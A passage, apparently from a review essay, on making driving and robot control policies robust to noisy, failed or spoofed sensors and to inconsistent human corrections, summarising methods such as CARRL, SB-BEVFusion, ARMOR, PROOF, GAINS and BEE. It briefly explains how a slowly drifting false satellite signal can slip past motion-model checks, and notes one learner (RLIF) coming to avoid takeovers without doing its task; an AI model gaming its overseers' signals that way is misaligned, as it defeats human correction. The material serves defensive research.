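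Oddly, IGCARL did better at ε = 0.05 than at 0.03, although the larger limit allows every disturbance that the smaller one does. A single policy's worst case can't improve when the adversary has more options. Either the researchers trained a separate policy for each limit, or the attack at 0.05 missed disturbances that would have caused more crashes. If the attack missed them, 87 per cent overstates how well the policy would do against the best possible adversary.

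A few well-timed disturbances may be enough to cause a crash. Fan, Lei and Chang (2025), in *Sharpening the Spear*, caused an undefended PPO policy to crash in 51 per cent of simulated left turns with no more than four disturbances per turn. Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense*, designed a defence called CARRL against this kind of attack. Their adversary can act up to five times in an episode of at most 30 steps, so attacked moments are rare in the training data. CARRL stores these moments separately and fills half of each training batch with them, so that ordinary driving does not dominate training.

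At ε = 0.05, CARRL completed 95.6 per cent of left turns, compared with 48.2 per cent for the best of the other methods. At ε = 0.07, its success rate fell to 61.3 per cent. Caution also slowed CARRL more than it slowed IGCARL. With true readings, CARRL and PPO both completed every turn, but CARRL averaged 10.98 m/s, 15 per cent slower than PPO's 12.97 m/s.

Wei and colleagues did not compare CARRL with IGCARL, so their results do not show that CARRL is better. The same method can also score differently in different studies. Without an attack, DARRL completed 98.5 per cent of turns in the IGCARL experiments and 81.7 per cent in the CARRL experiments. *RoAd-RL* (2026), a shared software library and benchmark for adversarial reinforcement learning, could make such comparisons fairer.

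### Predicting a crash from noisy readings

A policy can also become less sensitive to noise without training on it. Keswani and Bhattacharyya (2025), in *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations*, trained a second network to predict how soon the car would crash or leave the road. This network looks up to 60 steps ahead and gives a probability for each two-step interval. The policy receives these probabilities alongside its usual readings. Slightly different readings may lead to the same prediction, such as a likely crash within ten steps, so the prediction can steady the policy's response.

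The researchers replayed recorded traffic from Waymo's public motion dataset in the MetaDrive simulator. The simulated car received 120 lidar-like distance readings, with a range of 50 metres, and information about the road edges, its own motion and its route. Once the policies were trained, the researchers added random noise drawn from a bell curve to the distance readings and tested the policies on 500 scenes at each noise level. The car received 2 penalty points whenever it hit something or left the road. For CPO, an algorithm that tries to keep such penalties below a limit, the average per scene rose from about 2 points to more than 10, even at fairly low noise. With the predictions added, it stayed below 3 at every noise level tested.

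The predictions made CPO more cautious on clean data, lowering its success rate from 88 to 82 per cent and its average cost from 2.00 to 1.52. This trade-off did not occur with other algorithms. With P3O, for example, the predictions raised the success rate from 89 to 93 per cent and also reduced the cost. The results were less consistent on nuPlan, another driving dataset, where the predictions more than doubled the cost for two of the five algorithms.

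The predictions come from the same noisy lidar as everything else, so if the lidar misses a van completely, the network will probably miss the coming crash too. Computing a prediction took 52 milliseconds on average, so a car moving at 15 m/s would travel another 0.8 metres if it had to wait for the prediction before braking. Keswani and Bhattacharyya tested only random noise and say that more realistic sensor faults still need testing.

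### Where the protection stops

All the adversarial methods above depend on the error limit. In the braking example, a car can allow for a reading that is 2 metres too long by braking 2 metres earlier. But if a blinded camera shows an empty road, braking earlier doesn't help, because the reading never falls to the distance at which the car would brake. To be safe, the car would have to treat every clear road as possibly blocked. A phantom car also far exceeds a small limit, because it adds a whole vehicle to the list of neighbours rather than shifting an existing one by a few metres. Lost and spoofed sensors therefore need other defences, such as comparison with a second sensor.

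Robustness to one attack also may not carry over to another. Fan and colleagues found that an algorithm called TD3 changed its actions very little when they slightly disturbed a handful of sample readings. But in full left turns, many small errors added up, and their adversary reduced TD3's success rate to about 5 per cent at ε = 0.05. CARRL provides some evidence that robustness can carry over. It was trained against occasional attacks and still held up well when the adversary could act at every step, though both attacks made the same kind of change to the same 26 numbers.

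Wang and Liu tested a bigger change by placing a few extra onions and dishes around the kitchen in a simple cooking game, in positions chosen to confuse the policy. In one kitchen, this reduced an ordinary policy's score from 550 to 5. A policy trained with RADIAL, a method for resisting small input errors, scored 25 in the rearranged kitchen and only 304 in the normal one. A policy trained on rearranged kitchens scored 248 in the rearranged kitchen and 612 in the normal one. RADIAL made the policy worse at its normal task and gave it little protection against a change the method was not designed for. Driving is very different from a cooking game, but unfamiliar objects on a road raise the same problem.

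The driving experiments also omit perception, where many real faults begin. The policies received distances and speeds rather than camera images, and Charraut and colleagues state that their simulator assumes perception is fully solved. They explain that rewards alone provide too weak a signal to train the large networks that interpret images, and that realistic simulators are slow. Using a short list of numbers makes training practical, but it leaves out how a fault changes those numbers. Glare, for example, can remove the vehicle ahead from the list altogether, rather than add 5 per cent to its distance.

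Zhang and colleagues disturbed whole images, but only in Atari games. They allowed each pixel's brightness to change by at most 1/255 of its full range, too little for a person to notice. These changes lowered an ordinary Pong policy's score from a perfect 21 to −21, the worst possible, while a policy trained with their penalty still scored 21. Low sun can turn much of a camera image white, changing many pixels by far more than 1/255.

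## What can a robot do when a sensor fails outright or is deceived?

Allowing for small errors does not help a car when its lidar loses power, glare turns its camera image white, or a false satellite signal shifts its estimated position to the next street. The car then has to rely on its other sensors or on what it measured a few seconds ago, or switch to a safer manoeuvre that needs less information.

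### Training with sensors switched off

A policy that always has lidar in training is unlikely to learn to judge distance from camera images. If the lidar fails on the road, the policy receives a blank input that never appeared in training, and it has not learned to drive with the camera alone. In *Learning End-to-end Multimodal Sensor Policies for Autonomous Navigation*, Liu, Siravuru and colleagues (2017) proposed a remedy called sensor dropout.

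During training, the program blanks the entire input from a randomly chosen sensor and leaves the goal unchanged. A policy that learned to stop for a van from its lidar outline now has to stop for the same van using only the image. Over many examples, it learns to act on whatever inputs remain. Suddenly losing a sensor can make a vehicle jerk, because the policy may choose different actions with and without that sensor. Liu and colleagues therefore added a training penalty that brings those actions closer.

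Much of the recent work applies the idea to object detection, which locates nearby cars and people for the policy. In *SB-BEVFusion*, Essl, Moscati and colleagues (2026) modified BEVFusion, an established detector that turns camera images and lidar points into two overhead maps of the surroundings and then joins them. Their version averages the maps when it has both and uses the remaining one when it doesn't. They trained it on every scene once with both sensors, once with lidar alone and once with cameras alone.

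The table gives the results on nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives in Boston and Singapore. The score, mean average precision, runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more real objects and reports fewer false ones. UniBEV is an earlier detector that was also built to cope with missing sensors.

| Detector | Both sensors | Cameras lost | Lidar lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion | 66.9 | 56.4 | 1.1 |
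| SB-BEVFusion | 67.4 | 64.5 | 20.0 |
| UniBEV | 64.2 | 58.2 | 35.0 |

BEVFusion detected almost nothing without lidar. With the new training, losing the cameras did almost no harm, but losing the lidar still lowered the score by more than two thirds. Dropout trains a network to use the remaining sensors, but those may not measure distance well. *MambaFusion* (2026) shows the same imbalance in a detector trained with a 15 per cent chance of sensor dropout. The detector kept 85 per cent of its score without cameras and 67 per cent without lidar.

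A damaged sensor can be worse than a missing one. On a broader nuScenes score, SB-BEVFusion reached 69.6 with the cameras removed, but 64.6 with both sensors running in the mildest of three levels of simulated "camera fog" and 35.7 in the thickest. If the fog left the lidar data clear, as the label suggests, the detector would have done better to ignore the cameras. But it switches to a single sensor only when the other is absent, and a fogged camera still delivers images. *Perception Beyond the Visible* (2026) describes the same failure in a related task and reduces it by estimating each sensor's reliability before combining their data.

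The camera and lidar can also fail at the same time. In *ModalPatch*, Li, Ma and Li (2026) removed data from each sensor independently at random. At a 30 per cent loss rate, both were missing 9 per cent of the time, and the score of a detector called CMT fell from 70.1 to 42.9. Adding a module that predicts the missing data from the previous six frames raised the score to 58.8. At a 50 per cent loss rate, the module raised it from 27.2 to 44.2. The module can predict where a moving van will be, but not that a pedestrian has stepped into the road since the sensors failed.

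These scores come from recordings, in which a detection error has no effect on where the car goes next. *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco, 2026) compares recorded tests with live ones. The researchers collected 72 kinds of artificial camera and lidar disturbance and fed disturbed data to a full-size Volkswagen as it drove along a 450-metre public street. Some disturbances that looked mild on recordings led to lane departures or collisions in live driving, while others that badly degraded the recorded results had little visible effect on the live car. In live driving, a small steering error changes the next camera image, which can cause another error.

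### Learning from a teacher that knows the truth

A simulator provides exact information about the ground, the robot's position and any corrupted sensors. Teacher-student training uses this information in two stages. Researchers first train a teacher policy that receives the true state, so it can learn good actions without working out which readings are real. They then train a student that receives only what a real robot would measure to reproduce the teacher's actions and internal estimate, a list of numbers that summarises the situation.

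The student can partly make up for the missing information by using a sequence of readings. A single false terrain height looks the same as a correct one, but if the robot's foot then touches down 10 centimetres higher than expected, the two measurements together suggest that the ground is higher than the sensor indicated.

In *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild*, Miki, Lee and colleagues (2022) used this method on ANYmal, a four-legged robot. The teacher received exact terrain heights, ground friction and the forces on the robot's body. The student received joint and body measurements, along with a terrain map with artificial errors. In 60 per cent of training episodes, the errors were ordinary noise. In 30 per cent, they shifted the mapped terrain under each foot, as happens when a robot misjudges its position, and in 10 per cent, they were large enough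 to make the map useless.

The student combines its inputs roughly as follows:

internal estimate = running estimate + α × latest terrain features

The running estimate draws on current readings and memory. The network uses it to calculate α, a set of numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much each terrain feature contributes. When the map conflicts with readings from the legs, the network can lower α so that the robot walks mostly by touch.

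Miki and colleagues tested this by putting a block of soft foam in the robot's path. The sensors registered a solid step, so the robot prepared to stand on it, and its foot sank. The robot then lowered its estimate of the ground's height and kept the correction after lifting the foot. With its sensors completely covered, it went up and down a short flight of stairs. It bumped into the first step before climbing and landed hard on its front feet on the way down, but stayed upright.

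ANYmal completed a 2.2-kilometre mountain hike in Switzerland without falling, although overhanging plants sometimes caused severe errors in its map. It took 78 minutes, compared with a hiking planner's estimate of 76. People helped only by reattaching one of the robot's shoes and changing its batteries. Four ANYmals using the same controller later explored more than 1,700 metres of underground courses with dust, fog and smoke, and none fell.

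Touch makes this possible, but it has limits. An earlier ANYmal controller that walked by touch alone began to fail at steps 20 centimetres high, while the new one, with working sensors, reliably climbed 30.5 centimetres. Touch also gives no warning of a drop. Miki and colleagues note that when the map is incomplete near a cliff edge, the policy treats the ground as continuous and the robot may step off. A car has a similar problem with every obstacle, because touch would reveal an undetected van only once they had collided.

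### Training a drone to withstand false signals

*ARMOR* (Dash, Chan and colleagues, 2025) adapts teacher-student training to deliberate attacks on drones. Attackers can spoof satellite signals, disturb motion sensors with sound, distort a compass with magnetic fields, or mislead the optical sensor that measures sideways movement. A drone that relies on these signals may make a dangerous correction while its software detects nothing wrong.

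In the first stage, the teacher receives the drone's measured position, speed, orientation and rotation, and details of the attack: which sensor is affected, which readings are false, how large the error is and how long it lasts. It compresses these into an estimate of 20 values, each with a measure of uncertainty. The teacher is also trained to name the type of attack and reconstruct the original input, so that the estimate keeps the important information. The flight policy, trained by reinforcement learning, receives only this estimate. It is rewarded for approaching its goal and penalized for tilting or moving abruptly.

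In the second stage, the researchers replace the teacher with a student that receives the last 200 sets of measurements but no information about the attack. Training reduces three errors: the difference between the student's estimate and the teacher's, the difference between the resulting actions, and mistakes in naming the attack. The flight policy stays the same.

Dash and colleagues compared ARMOR with two other methods. HRP switches between a learned policy and a conventional stabilising controller, and RARL trains a policy against an adversary, much as the methods for small disturbances do. The table shows how often each method completed its mission.

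| Sensor attacked | False signal | HRP | RARL | ARMOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite positioning | Drift of 1–20 m | 40% | 82% | 87% |
| Gyroscope | Oscillation of 1–90° | 32% | 78% | 83% |
| Accelerometer | Oscillation of 0.5–1 m/s² | 30% | 80% | 83% |
| Compass | Random error of 10–90° | 62% | 92% | 94% |
| Optical flow | Random error of 0.1–0.5 m/s | 46% | 83% | 90% |

HRP crashed in 15 to 60 per cent of missions, depending on the attack, while RARL and ARMOR never crashed. An ordinary policy with the same design but no teacher or student crashed in every mission under the satellite and gyroscope attacks. ARMOR's lead over RARL in the table averages only about 4 percentage points, but ARMOR needed only about half as many training steps to reach a similar reward.

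The difference was much larger for unfamiliar attacks. When the researchers trained both methods only on false satellite signals and then attacked the gyroscope, ARMOR completed 60 per cent of missions without crashing. RARL completed none and crashed in 60 per cent. When they swapped the two attacks, ARMOR completed 70 per cent and RARL 5 per cent. Adding a simultaneous attack on the accelerometer lowered ARMOR's success rate to between 50 and 55 per cent, with crashes in up to 10 per cent of missions.

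ARMOR also did better when the false satellite position drifted gradually away from the true one. It completed 81 per cent of missions without a crash, compared with 63 per cent for RARL, which crashed in 18 per cent. However, a mission counted as successful if the drone finished within 5 metres of its goal. Under this attack ARMOR was off course by 3.2 metres on average, which may be acceptable over a field but not beside a building.

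Dash and colleagues tested only one simulated quadcopter in one simulator, and they assumed that the attacker could not tamper with the motors or onboard software. On a real drone, vibration, wind and radio interference could produce patterns that the student was not trained on.

### How to tell that a sensor is wrong

ANYmal and ARMOR can react without first declaring a sensor faulty. So can an earlier drone policy from Fei, Tu and colleagues' *Learn-to-Recover*, which runs constantly alongside the ordinary flight controller. But a machine has to detect a fault before it can respond by ignoring the sensor, slowing down or calling for help.

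One test compares each reading with a motion model's prediction of where the vehicle should be. A car travelling at 15 m/s should move 1.5 metres in a tenth of a second. If its satellite position moves 9 metres in that time, the reading is 7.5 metres from the prediction and the software can reject it.

An attacker can get past this test by moving the false position slowly. At 0.2 m/s, it shifts by only 2 centimetres between readings, which is well within normal error, but after a minute it is 12 metres out. Comparing it with a position calculated from the accelerometer over the whole minute would not reliably reveal the attack, because the accelerometer's own drift can reach 18 metres in that time. A car, unlike a drone, can also count the turns of its wheels, which gives a steadier measure of distance.

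The test also needs a threshold. Suppose a healthy sensor's errors follow a bell curve and the software raises an alarm whenever a reading is more than three standard deviations from the prediction. About 0.27 per cent of healthy readings would trigger the alarm, so at ten readings a second there would be a false alarm about every 37 seconds. If the software waits for three such readings in a row, false alarms fall to about one in 59 days of continuous driving, but it detects a real fault two readings later, after a car at 15 m/s has travelled another 3 metres. The calculation assumes that each error is independent of the last. Spray can disturb a lidar for several seconds, so real false alarms would be more frequent.

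Comparing two sensors' readings shows whether they conflict, but not which one is wrong. In the invented case of the car behind the lorry, the lidar and radar readings of the gap conflict, and the sun-blinded camera can't show which is right. The radar detects nothing in the gap, but that isn't conclusive, because a piece of wood or plastic may reflect radio waves too weakly to register.

A network can learn to judge from sensor data how reliable that data is. Tao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation*, trained one on camera images and lidar scans with 13 kinds of artificial fault, using an exact record of which parts they had damaged. The network learned to estimate how unreliable each part was, so the software need not discard a whole image because of mud on one corner of the lens.

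The system was tested in the CARLA driving simulator, where a score out of 100 combines the distance completed with penalties for collisions and other violations. With damaged camera images, it scored 42.6, compared with 32.1 for TransFuser, an established driving system. With damaged lidar data, it scored 44.9 and TransFuser scored 36.4. These are clear improvements, but a score in the forties still reflects many violations or unfinished routes.

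The network's estimate of unreliability rose to 37.5 times its normal level when the camera signal vanished, but to only 1.1 times when the colours shifted. The colour shift was mild, and Tao and colleagues did not establish whether it affected the driving. They also found that the network could no longer pick out reliable parts of the data after a total loss of signal, and they suggest adding a separate check of the sensor's health or a fallback policy.

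### What the robot falls back on

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *PROOF*, built a detector and a fallback for the Unitree Go2, a 15-kilogram four-legged robot with a single depth camera, which measures the distance to each point in view. They trained a teacher policy with its terrain map hidden at random times, so it learned to walk both with the map and with body sensors alone. A student policy estimates the terrain from the camera, along with the uncertainty of that estimate. It calculates a score between 0 and 1 from these estimates and the body sensors. If the score falls below 0.5, the software stops using the camera, and it resumes only when the score reaches 0.8. The gap between the two thresholds keeps the robot from switching rapidly between ways of walking.

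In simulation, with severely corrupted images, the robot crossed slopes, stairs and rough ground in 95 to 100 per cent of trials. A version without the detector managed 73 to 96 per cent. A version whose teacher had never practised without the map failed every time. The teacher's practice without the map therefore mattered far more than the detector, which makes sense because a robot that can't walk without images gains little from detecting a bad one.

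Wang and colleagues then tested the real robot on flat ground and stairs. They covered the camera, shone a torch into it, waved a mirror in front of it and corrupted its images in software, with five trials for each speed and type of ground. The robot succeeded in nearly all trials. Most failures came from strong artificial blur on stairs, where it succeeded in three of five trials at 0.5 m/s and two of five at 1 m/s. Five trials are too few to establish a low failure rate, because a robot that fails a quarter of the time would still have a 24 per cent chance of completing all five.

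The study also shows how a false alarm can arise. When the robot jumped across a gap, the edge moved out of view and the robot's uncertainty rose sharply, even though the camera was working. A detector that relied only on uncertainty could have blocked the camera's input mid-jump.

Walking by touch also can't get a robot across a gap it can't see, and Wang and colleagues tested the fallback only on ground that doesn't require foresight. *CAP* (2026) simulated a humanoid robot that switches to blind walking when its depth images are bad. With heavily corrupted images, the robot succeeded on stairs 81 per cent of the time, but never on platforms, gaps or hurdles.

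CAP's own method trains a network to reconstruct a clean depth image from a damaged one, while the policy still uses the body sensors. It averaged 98 per cent across the same four obstacles. The comparison probably exaggerates the weakness of switching, because the switching robot had trained with only ordinary sensor noise. CAP also needs some usable part of the image to reconstruct the rest from, and the researchers tested near-total loss only on stairs. They also ran the method on a real humanoid, indoors and outdoors, with a partly covered camera and other image faults.

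### Sensors that fail together

Extra sensors help most when they fail for different reasons. Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss an obstacle once in 1,000 encounters. If their failures were unrelated, both would miss the same obstacle once in a million encounters. But suppose all the misses happen in thick fog, which is present in 1 per cent of encounters, and that in fog each sensor independently misses one obstacle in ten. Each still misses one in 1,000 overall, but both miss the same obstacle once in 10,000 encounters, 100 times as often as if their failures were unrelated.

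Two sensors can also fail together because they share a power supply. If one fuse feeds both, the second sensor gives no protection when the fuse blows. The same applies to a shared computer, clock or mounting bracket, and copies of the same software can make the same mistake. Li, Ma and Li's random losses don't represent shared faults well. At their 10 per cent loss rate, both sensors were lost together 1 per cent of the time, but if a shared power fault caused every loss, both would be lost 10 per cent of the time.

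Snow blinded ANYmal's depth cameras with reflected light. It also made the robot's feet slip, which threw off its estimate of its own position. ANYmal uses that estimate to build its terrain map, so the slipping also corrupted whatever the cameras could still measure. The robot stayed upright because it could feel each foothold. Comparing its map with its estimated position would not have been an independent check, because the slipping affected both.

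Software that decides which sensor to trust can also struggle when both are bad. Tao and colleagues' system gives the camera and lidar weights that add up to one. When they corrupted both sensors, the system sharply cut the lidar's weight and raised the camera's, even as the camera's images got worse. It still scored 38.2 in CARLA, against 24.5 for TransFuser. But relative weights can't show that neither sensor is good enough, so the system also calculates an overall uncertainty that a separate safety controller could use to slow the car.

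### When stopping is dangerous

A car that can no longer sense the road still needs nearly 19 metres to brake from 15 m/s, and over that distance it must rely on information from before the fault. Pulling onto the shoulder is usually better than stopping in the lane, but it takes longer and requires information about whether the space beside the car is clear. The car therefore needs enough working sensors, or a recent enough map, to complete the manoeuvre after the main system fails.

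Fog can make stopping in a traffic lane particularly dangerous, because the drivers behind can't see well either. Suppose a driver approaches at 30 m/s, first sees the stopped car from 60 metres away and takes 1.5 seconds to react. The driver covers 45 metres before braking begins. Even after braking at 6 m/s² over the last 15 metres, the driver still hits the stopped car at about 27 m/s. Continuing slowly with hazard lights on may be safer, if the driverless car can still detect what is ahead.

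A drone cannot hover in place without measuring its position. If a false satellite signal places it 5 metres too far east, it will fly 5 metres west to correct the error. If it cuts its motors at a height of 30 metres, it hits the ground about 2.5 seconds later at 24 m/s. It could instead use its gyroscope to stay level and descend at 1 m/s, but the descent would take 30 seconds, during which a 5 m/s wind could carry it up to 150 metres away.

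## How can a learner discount bad human corrections?

A person who corrects a car or robot during training may take over at the wrong moment or control it badly afterwards. Both errors go into the training data, and a learner that replays its data may train on the same bad correction many times. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to give some corrections less weight. Their methods rely on different assumptions about how much people get right.

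### How much people's timing varies

In *GAINS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked two operators to watch 100 videos of a robot failing at handling tasks. Each operator watched every video five times and marked when they would have taken over. For both, more than half of the takeovers differed in timing by more than 10 frames (a third of a second at 30 frames per second). One operator was much less consistent, with 39 per cent of takeovers differing by 20 to 50 frames and 13 per cent by more than 100 frames (over 3.3 seconds).

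A car at 15 m/s travels 5 metres in a third of a second and 50 metres in 3.3 seconds. In the earlier braking example, the car needed 20.25 metres to stop. If the supervisor brakes at that distance, the car stops just short of the obstacle. If the supervisor brakes a second later, only 5.25 metres remain and the car hits it at about 13 m/s.

Even in a simulator, where nobody gets hurt, the supervisor's delay affects what the policy learns. Many methods penalise the action just before a takeover. If the policy acts ten times a second, a one-second delay puts the penalty ten actions after the mistake. Repeated updates pass the penalty back to earlier actions, multiplying it by a factor γ at each step. With γ at 0.97, the value used in GAINS, the mistake receives 74 per cent of the penalty, while the ten actions after it, which may have been harmless, all receive more. If the supervisor reacts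 faster next time, fewer actions follow the mistake, so the same mistake receives a larger penalty.

The study involved only two people, who watched recordings of robots rather than supervising a car. Familiarity with the videos may have made them more consistent on the second viewing than they would be with a live event. Because nobody defined the correct moment to take over, the results show how much the timing varied but not how late it was.

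### Copying every correction

The simplest approach is to imitate whatever the person does after taking over. HG-DAgger, a widely used method from 2019, adds these actions to the training examples and treats them all as correct. This works if the person is skilled and can take control smoothly.

*ROVE* (2026) tested that assumption on a humanoid robot with many-jointed hands, which an operator controlled through motion capture and a virtual reality headset. When the robot was about to fail, a supervisor paused it, and the operator tried to match its pose before taking over. The match was never perfect, and the operator could not feel what the robot's hands were touching. Even skilled operators often hesitated or pulled a hand back before making progress. A policy trained on these corrections with HG-DAgger picked up the operators' hesitation, and it did worse than a policy trained only on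 demonstrations, both at putting bread into a toaster and at erasing a whiteboard.

ROVE's own method gives less weight to the start of each takeover. It subtracts one point for every step and applies a 500-point penalty when a run fails without human help. It applies the same penalty at the moment in a takeover when the operator begins to make steady progress. The operator's hesitation before that moment therefore leads to a penalty, as the robot's mistakes do, and only the actions after it count as recovery.

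The method also gives more weight to the better outcomes in its data when it estimates values. Suppose half the recorded recoveries from the same position take 100 more steps and half take 300. The average value is −200, but giving the better outcomes nine times the weight raises the estimate to −120. A slow recovery falls further below −120 than below −200, so the policy is less likely to learn from it as a good example.

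Over three rounds of collecting data and retraining, ROVE's success rate rose from 45 to 80 per cent on the whiteboard task and from 57 to 87 per cent on the toaster task. Each round also added new data, so better handling of corrections explains only part of the gain. A more direct test moved the penalty to the start of the takeover, so that hesitation counted as recovery. Success on the whiteboard task fell from 65 to 50 per cent, but with 20 trials per version, that is a difference of three successes and could be chance.

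### Weighting a correction by its expected result

A learner can also check whether the person's action looks better than its own. In *Prioritized Experience-based Reinforcement Learning with Human Guidance for Autonomous Driving*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2021) used this comparison to decide how often to replay each correction:

priority = prediction error + small constant + exp(*Q*(human action) − *Q*(policy's action))

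Here *Q* is the estimated value of an action in the situation where the person took over. The prediction error measures how far the current estimate is from what happened, so the learner also replays surprising events more often. With a prediction error of 0.5, a human action that looks 2 points better than the policy's has a priority of about 7.9, and one that looks 2 points worse has a priority of about 0.6. If the chance of replay is proportional to priority, the learner replays the first correction about 12 times as often as the second.

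The policy still imitates bad corrections, but less often. The method also needs good value estimates, which a new learner does not have. When Wu and colleagues compared versions of their method, ranking corrections only by prediction error gave faster early progress, while ranking them only by the difference in value led to better final performance. They attribute this to the time the value network needs to learn. Bad corrections may therefore do the most damage early in training, when the policy most needs help.

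The researchers tested robustness in the CARLA driving simulator, on an unprotected left turn and in congested highway traffic. They used a model trained to imitate people in place of the human supervisor, and replaced a third of its demonstrations with random actions. Their method then drove about as far before a failure as it had with good guidance. A method that imitated every correction did 2.1 per cent worse, and one that did not imitate them at all did 3.6 per cent better.

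The result is encouraging, but the test was too easy to show much. Replacing a third of the demonstrations reduced an ordinary imitator's performance by only 2 per cent, so a better method had little damage to prevent. Distance also left little room for the methods to differ in the left turn, where all three had averaged between 20.4 and 21.3 metres with good guidance, close to the maximum. And random actions are unlike most human mistakes. A tired driver who brakes late does so in much the same way each time, so the errors don't cancel out.

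### Using only the decision to take over

Someone who drives badly may still recognise when a car is about to crash. RLIF, a method that Luo and colleagues published in 2024, therefore treats a takeover as a sign that the policy has done something wrong, without assuming that the person's next action is right. It penalises the action just before the takeover and uses reinforcement learning to find a better one, so a clumsy correction does little harm as long as it comes at the right time.

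In its original form, RLIF receives no reward for completing the task. In the GAINS experiments, it improved for about 3,000 training steps on a simulated cabinet-opening task and then got rapidly worse. Zhang and colleagues explain that it was learning mainly to avoid takeovers, which a robot can do without opening the cabinet. They added rewards for success and penalties for unsafe movements before comparing RLIF with their own method.

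RLIF's other weakness is that it depends on well-timed takeovers. Even with the added rewards, it did poorly when a real robot had to insert a USB plug. The researchers suggest that takeovers came late or at the wrong moment because the operator's view was partly blocked and the task demanded great precision. If the timing of takeovers is the only information RLIF gets from the person, it can't compensate when that timing is bad.

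### Varying the weight by situation and by joint

Human corrections may be reliable in some situations and erratic in others. SiLRI, a 2025 robot-learning method, learns how consistently people act in each situation. It keeps the policy closer to their actions where those actions are more consistent.

*BEE* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to each part of an action. An operator guiding a robot's hand towards a phone socket may always turn one joint by nearly the same amount but move another differently every time. BEE therefore sets a separate limit for each joint, whereas SiLRI sets one for the whole action.

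BEE starts with a large pretrained robot policy, which proposes a movement, and trains a smaller policy to adjust it. A separate network learns from corrections how a person would change the proposal and how much their changes vary. Training then rewards success, but requires that

(1/*D*) × Σᵢ (*a*ᵢ − *h*ᵢ)² / σᵢ² ≤ a fixed limit

where *D* is the number of parts in the action, *a*ᵢ is what the policy does with part *i*, *h*ᵢ is what the network predicts a person would do, and σᵢ is the predicted spread of human corrections. On the phone-charging task, the spread was about three times as large for the most variable joint as for the most consistent one. Because the formula divides by the square of the spread, moving the consistent joint away from the human action counts nine times as much as moving the variable joint by the same amount. Training also adjusts how strictly to enforce the limit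 in each situation.

The researchers compared BEE with RLT, which uses the same kind of pretrained policy but doesn't distinguish reliable corrections from erratic ones. Both methods had the same amount of robot data. The table shows the results on three real tasks, with 60 trials per method on each task.

| Task | RLT success | BEE success | Human control in training, RLT | Human control in training, BEE |
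|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plugging in a phone charger | 58% | 100% | 23% | 12% |
| Hanging up a snack packet | 22% | 85% | 62% | 17% |
| Aligning a cloth | 73% | 90% | 85% | 65% |

RLT reached 97 per cent on phone charging with about three times as much data, so part of BEE's advantage is that it learns faster. The two methods also differ in several ways, so a better test of the separate limits is a version of BEE with one limit for the whole action. This version matched the full method on phone charging, where the pretrained policy already succeeded 90 per cent of the time, but did far worse on the snack packet, where the pretrained policy always failed. The separate limits therefore seem to help most when the robot has a lot to learn from people.

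Zhao and colleagues also tried SiLRI on some of their tasks and report that it was not competitive when given the same amount of data. They caution that BEE's estimates of human consistency are less reliable where there are few corrections, and they leave learning from several operators to future work. Several operators could be a problem for BEE because two people may each be consistent but prefer different movements. The average of those movements may be one that neither person would make, such as driving straight at an obstacle that one passes on the left and the other on the right.

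### Learning a spread of outcomes

GAINS assumes less about timing than RLIF does. If people take over at different moments in similar situations, the same action will sometimes lead to success and sometimes to a penalty. An ordinary value estimate averages these outcomes. GAINS instead predicts their spread as a set of quantiles. The 0.3 quantile, for example, is a total reward that 30 per cent of outcomes fall below. The method then samples several possible actions from its policy and chooses

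the action *a* with the largest Σ *z*_τ(*s*, *a*), summed over all τ up to a threshold

where *z*_τ(*s*, *a*) is the τ quantile for action *a* in situation *s*. Zhang and colleagues set the threshold at 0.5 or 0.7, depending on the task, so the method ignores the best half or the best 30 per cent of predicted outcomes when it compares actions.

Suppose a car tries to overtake a slower vehicle ten times. It succeeds seven times, earning a total reward of 10 each time, and the supervisor takes over three times, when it earns −1. Staying behind always earns 6. Overtaking has the higher average reward, 6.7, but its five worst outcomes average only 3.4, so GAINS would stay behind.

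This choice is sensible if the three takeovers prevented crashes, but not if the supervisor was nervous and the overtaking was safe. GAINS would make the same choice either way. Its caution offers some protection when people usually spot danger but react at inconsistent times. It could also make a car too timid when people often take over for no reason.

The researchers tested GAINS on four simulated tasks and two real ones. In simulation, people decided when to take over but trained expert policies supplied the actions, so these tests included natural errors in timing but no clumsy human corrections. GAINS succeeded 94 per cent of the time at arranging boxes, and the researchers reported a 44 per cent improvement over RLIF. On two easier tasks, a method that imitates the better-looking actions succeeded about as often as GAINS. Of the methods compared with GAINS, it learned the fastest.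 It had less need to discount corrections because the expert policies gave it good actions to copy.

In tests on real robot arms, people chose both when to correct the robot and which actions to use. After 35 to 60 minutes of training, GAINS succeeded in more than 90 per cent of attempts at picking up a spoon and at inserting a USB plug. These figures come from three training runs, with any attempt that needed human help counted as a failure. The trained robots also finished faster than people had in their demonstrations, which would be unlikely with imitation alone.

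It is less clear how much of this success comes from handling inconsistent timing. When the researchers removed the cautious choice of actions from GAINS on the box task, success fell by 13.4 per cent and the number of safety violations in training rose by 28 on average. Success fell by 30.7 per cent when they removed an adjustment that helps the learner use large but rare success rewards. That adjustment would be useful even with a perfectly consistent supervisor. The researchers did not deliberately delay takeovers, so we can't tell from these experiments whether GAINS would tolerate a delay of one or three seconds.

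### Choosing between a person and a traffic model

Huang and colleagues proposed a driving method called physics-enhanced reinforcement learning with human feedback (PE-RLHF), in which the "physics" is a pair of traffic models. When a person takes over, the software also calculates what these models would do, then carries out whichever action, the person's or the models', it predicts will work better.

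One model controls speed. It sets the acceleration to

*a* × [1 − (*v*/*v*₀)⁴ − (*s*\*/*s*)²]

where *a* is the maximum acceleration, *v* is the current speed, *v*₀ is the desired speed, *s* is the gap to the vehicle ahead and *s*\* is the desired gap. With the settings in the paper, a car following another at 15 m/s wants a gap of 10 metres plus 1.5 seconds of travel, or 32.5 metres. If its desired speed is 20 m/s, it roughly holds its speed when the gap is 40 metres and brakes at about 1 m/s² when the gap is 30 metres. The other model changes lanes when the car would gain enough acceleration from doing so, after a small allowance for the effect on the drivers behind.

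The software chooses between the two actions as follows:

use the human action if *Q*(human action) − *Q*(traffic-model action) ≥ 0.5; otherwise use the traffic model's

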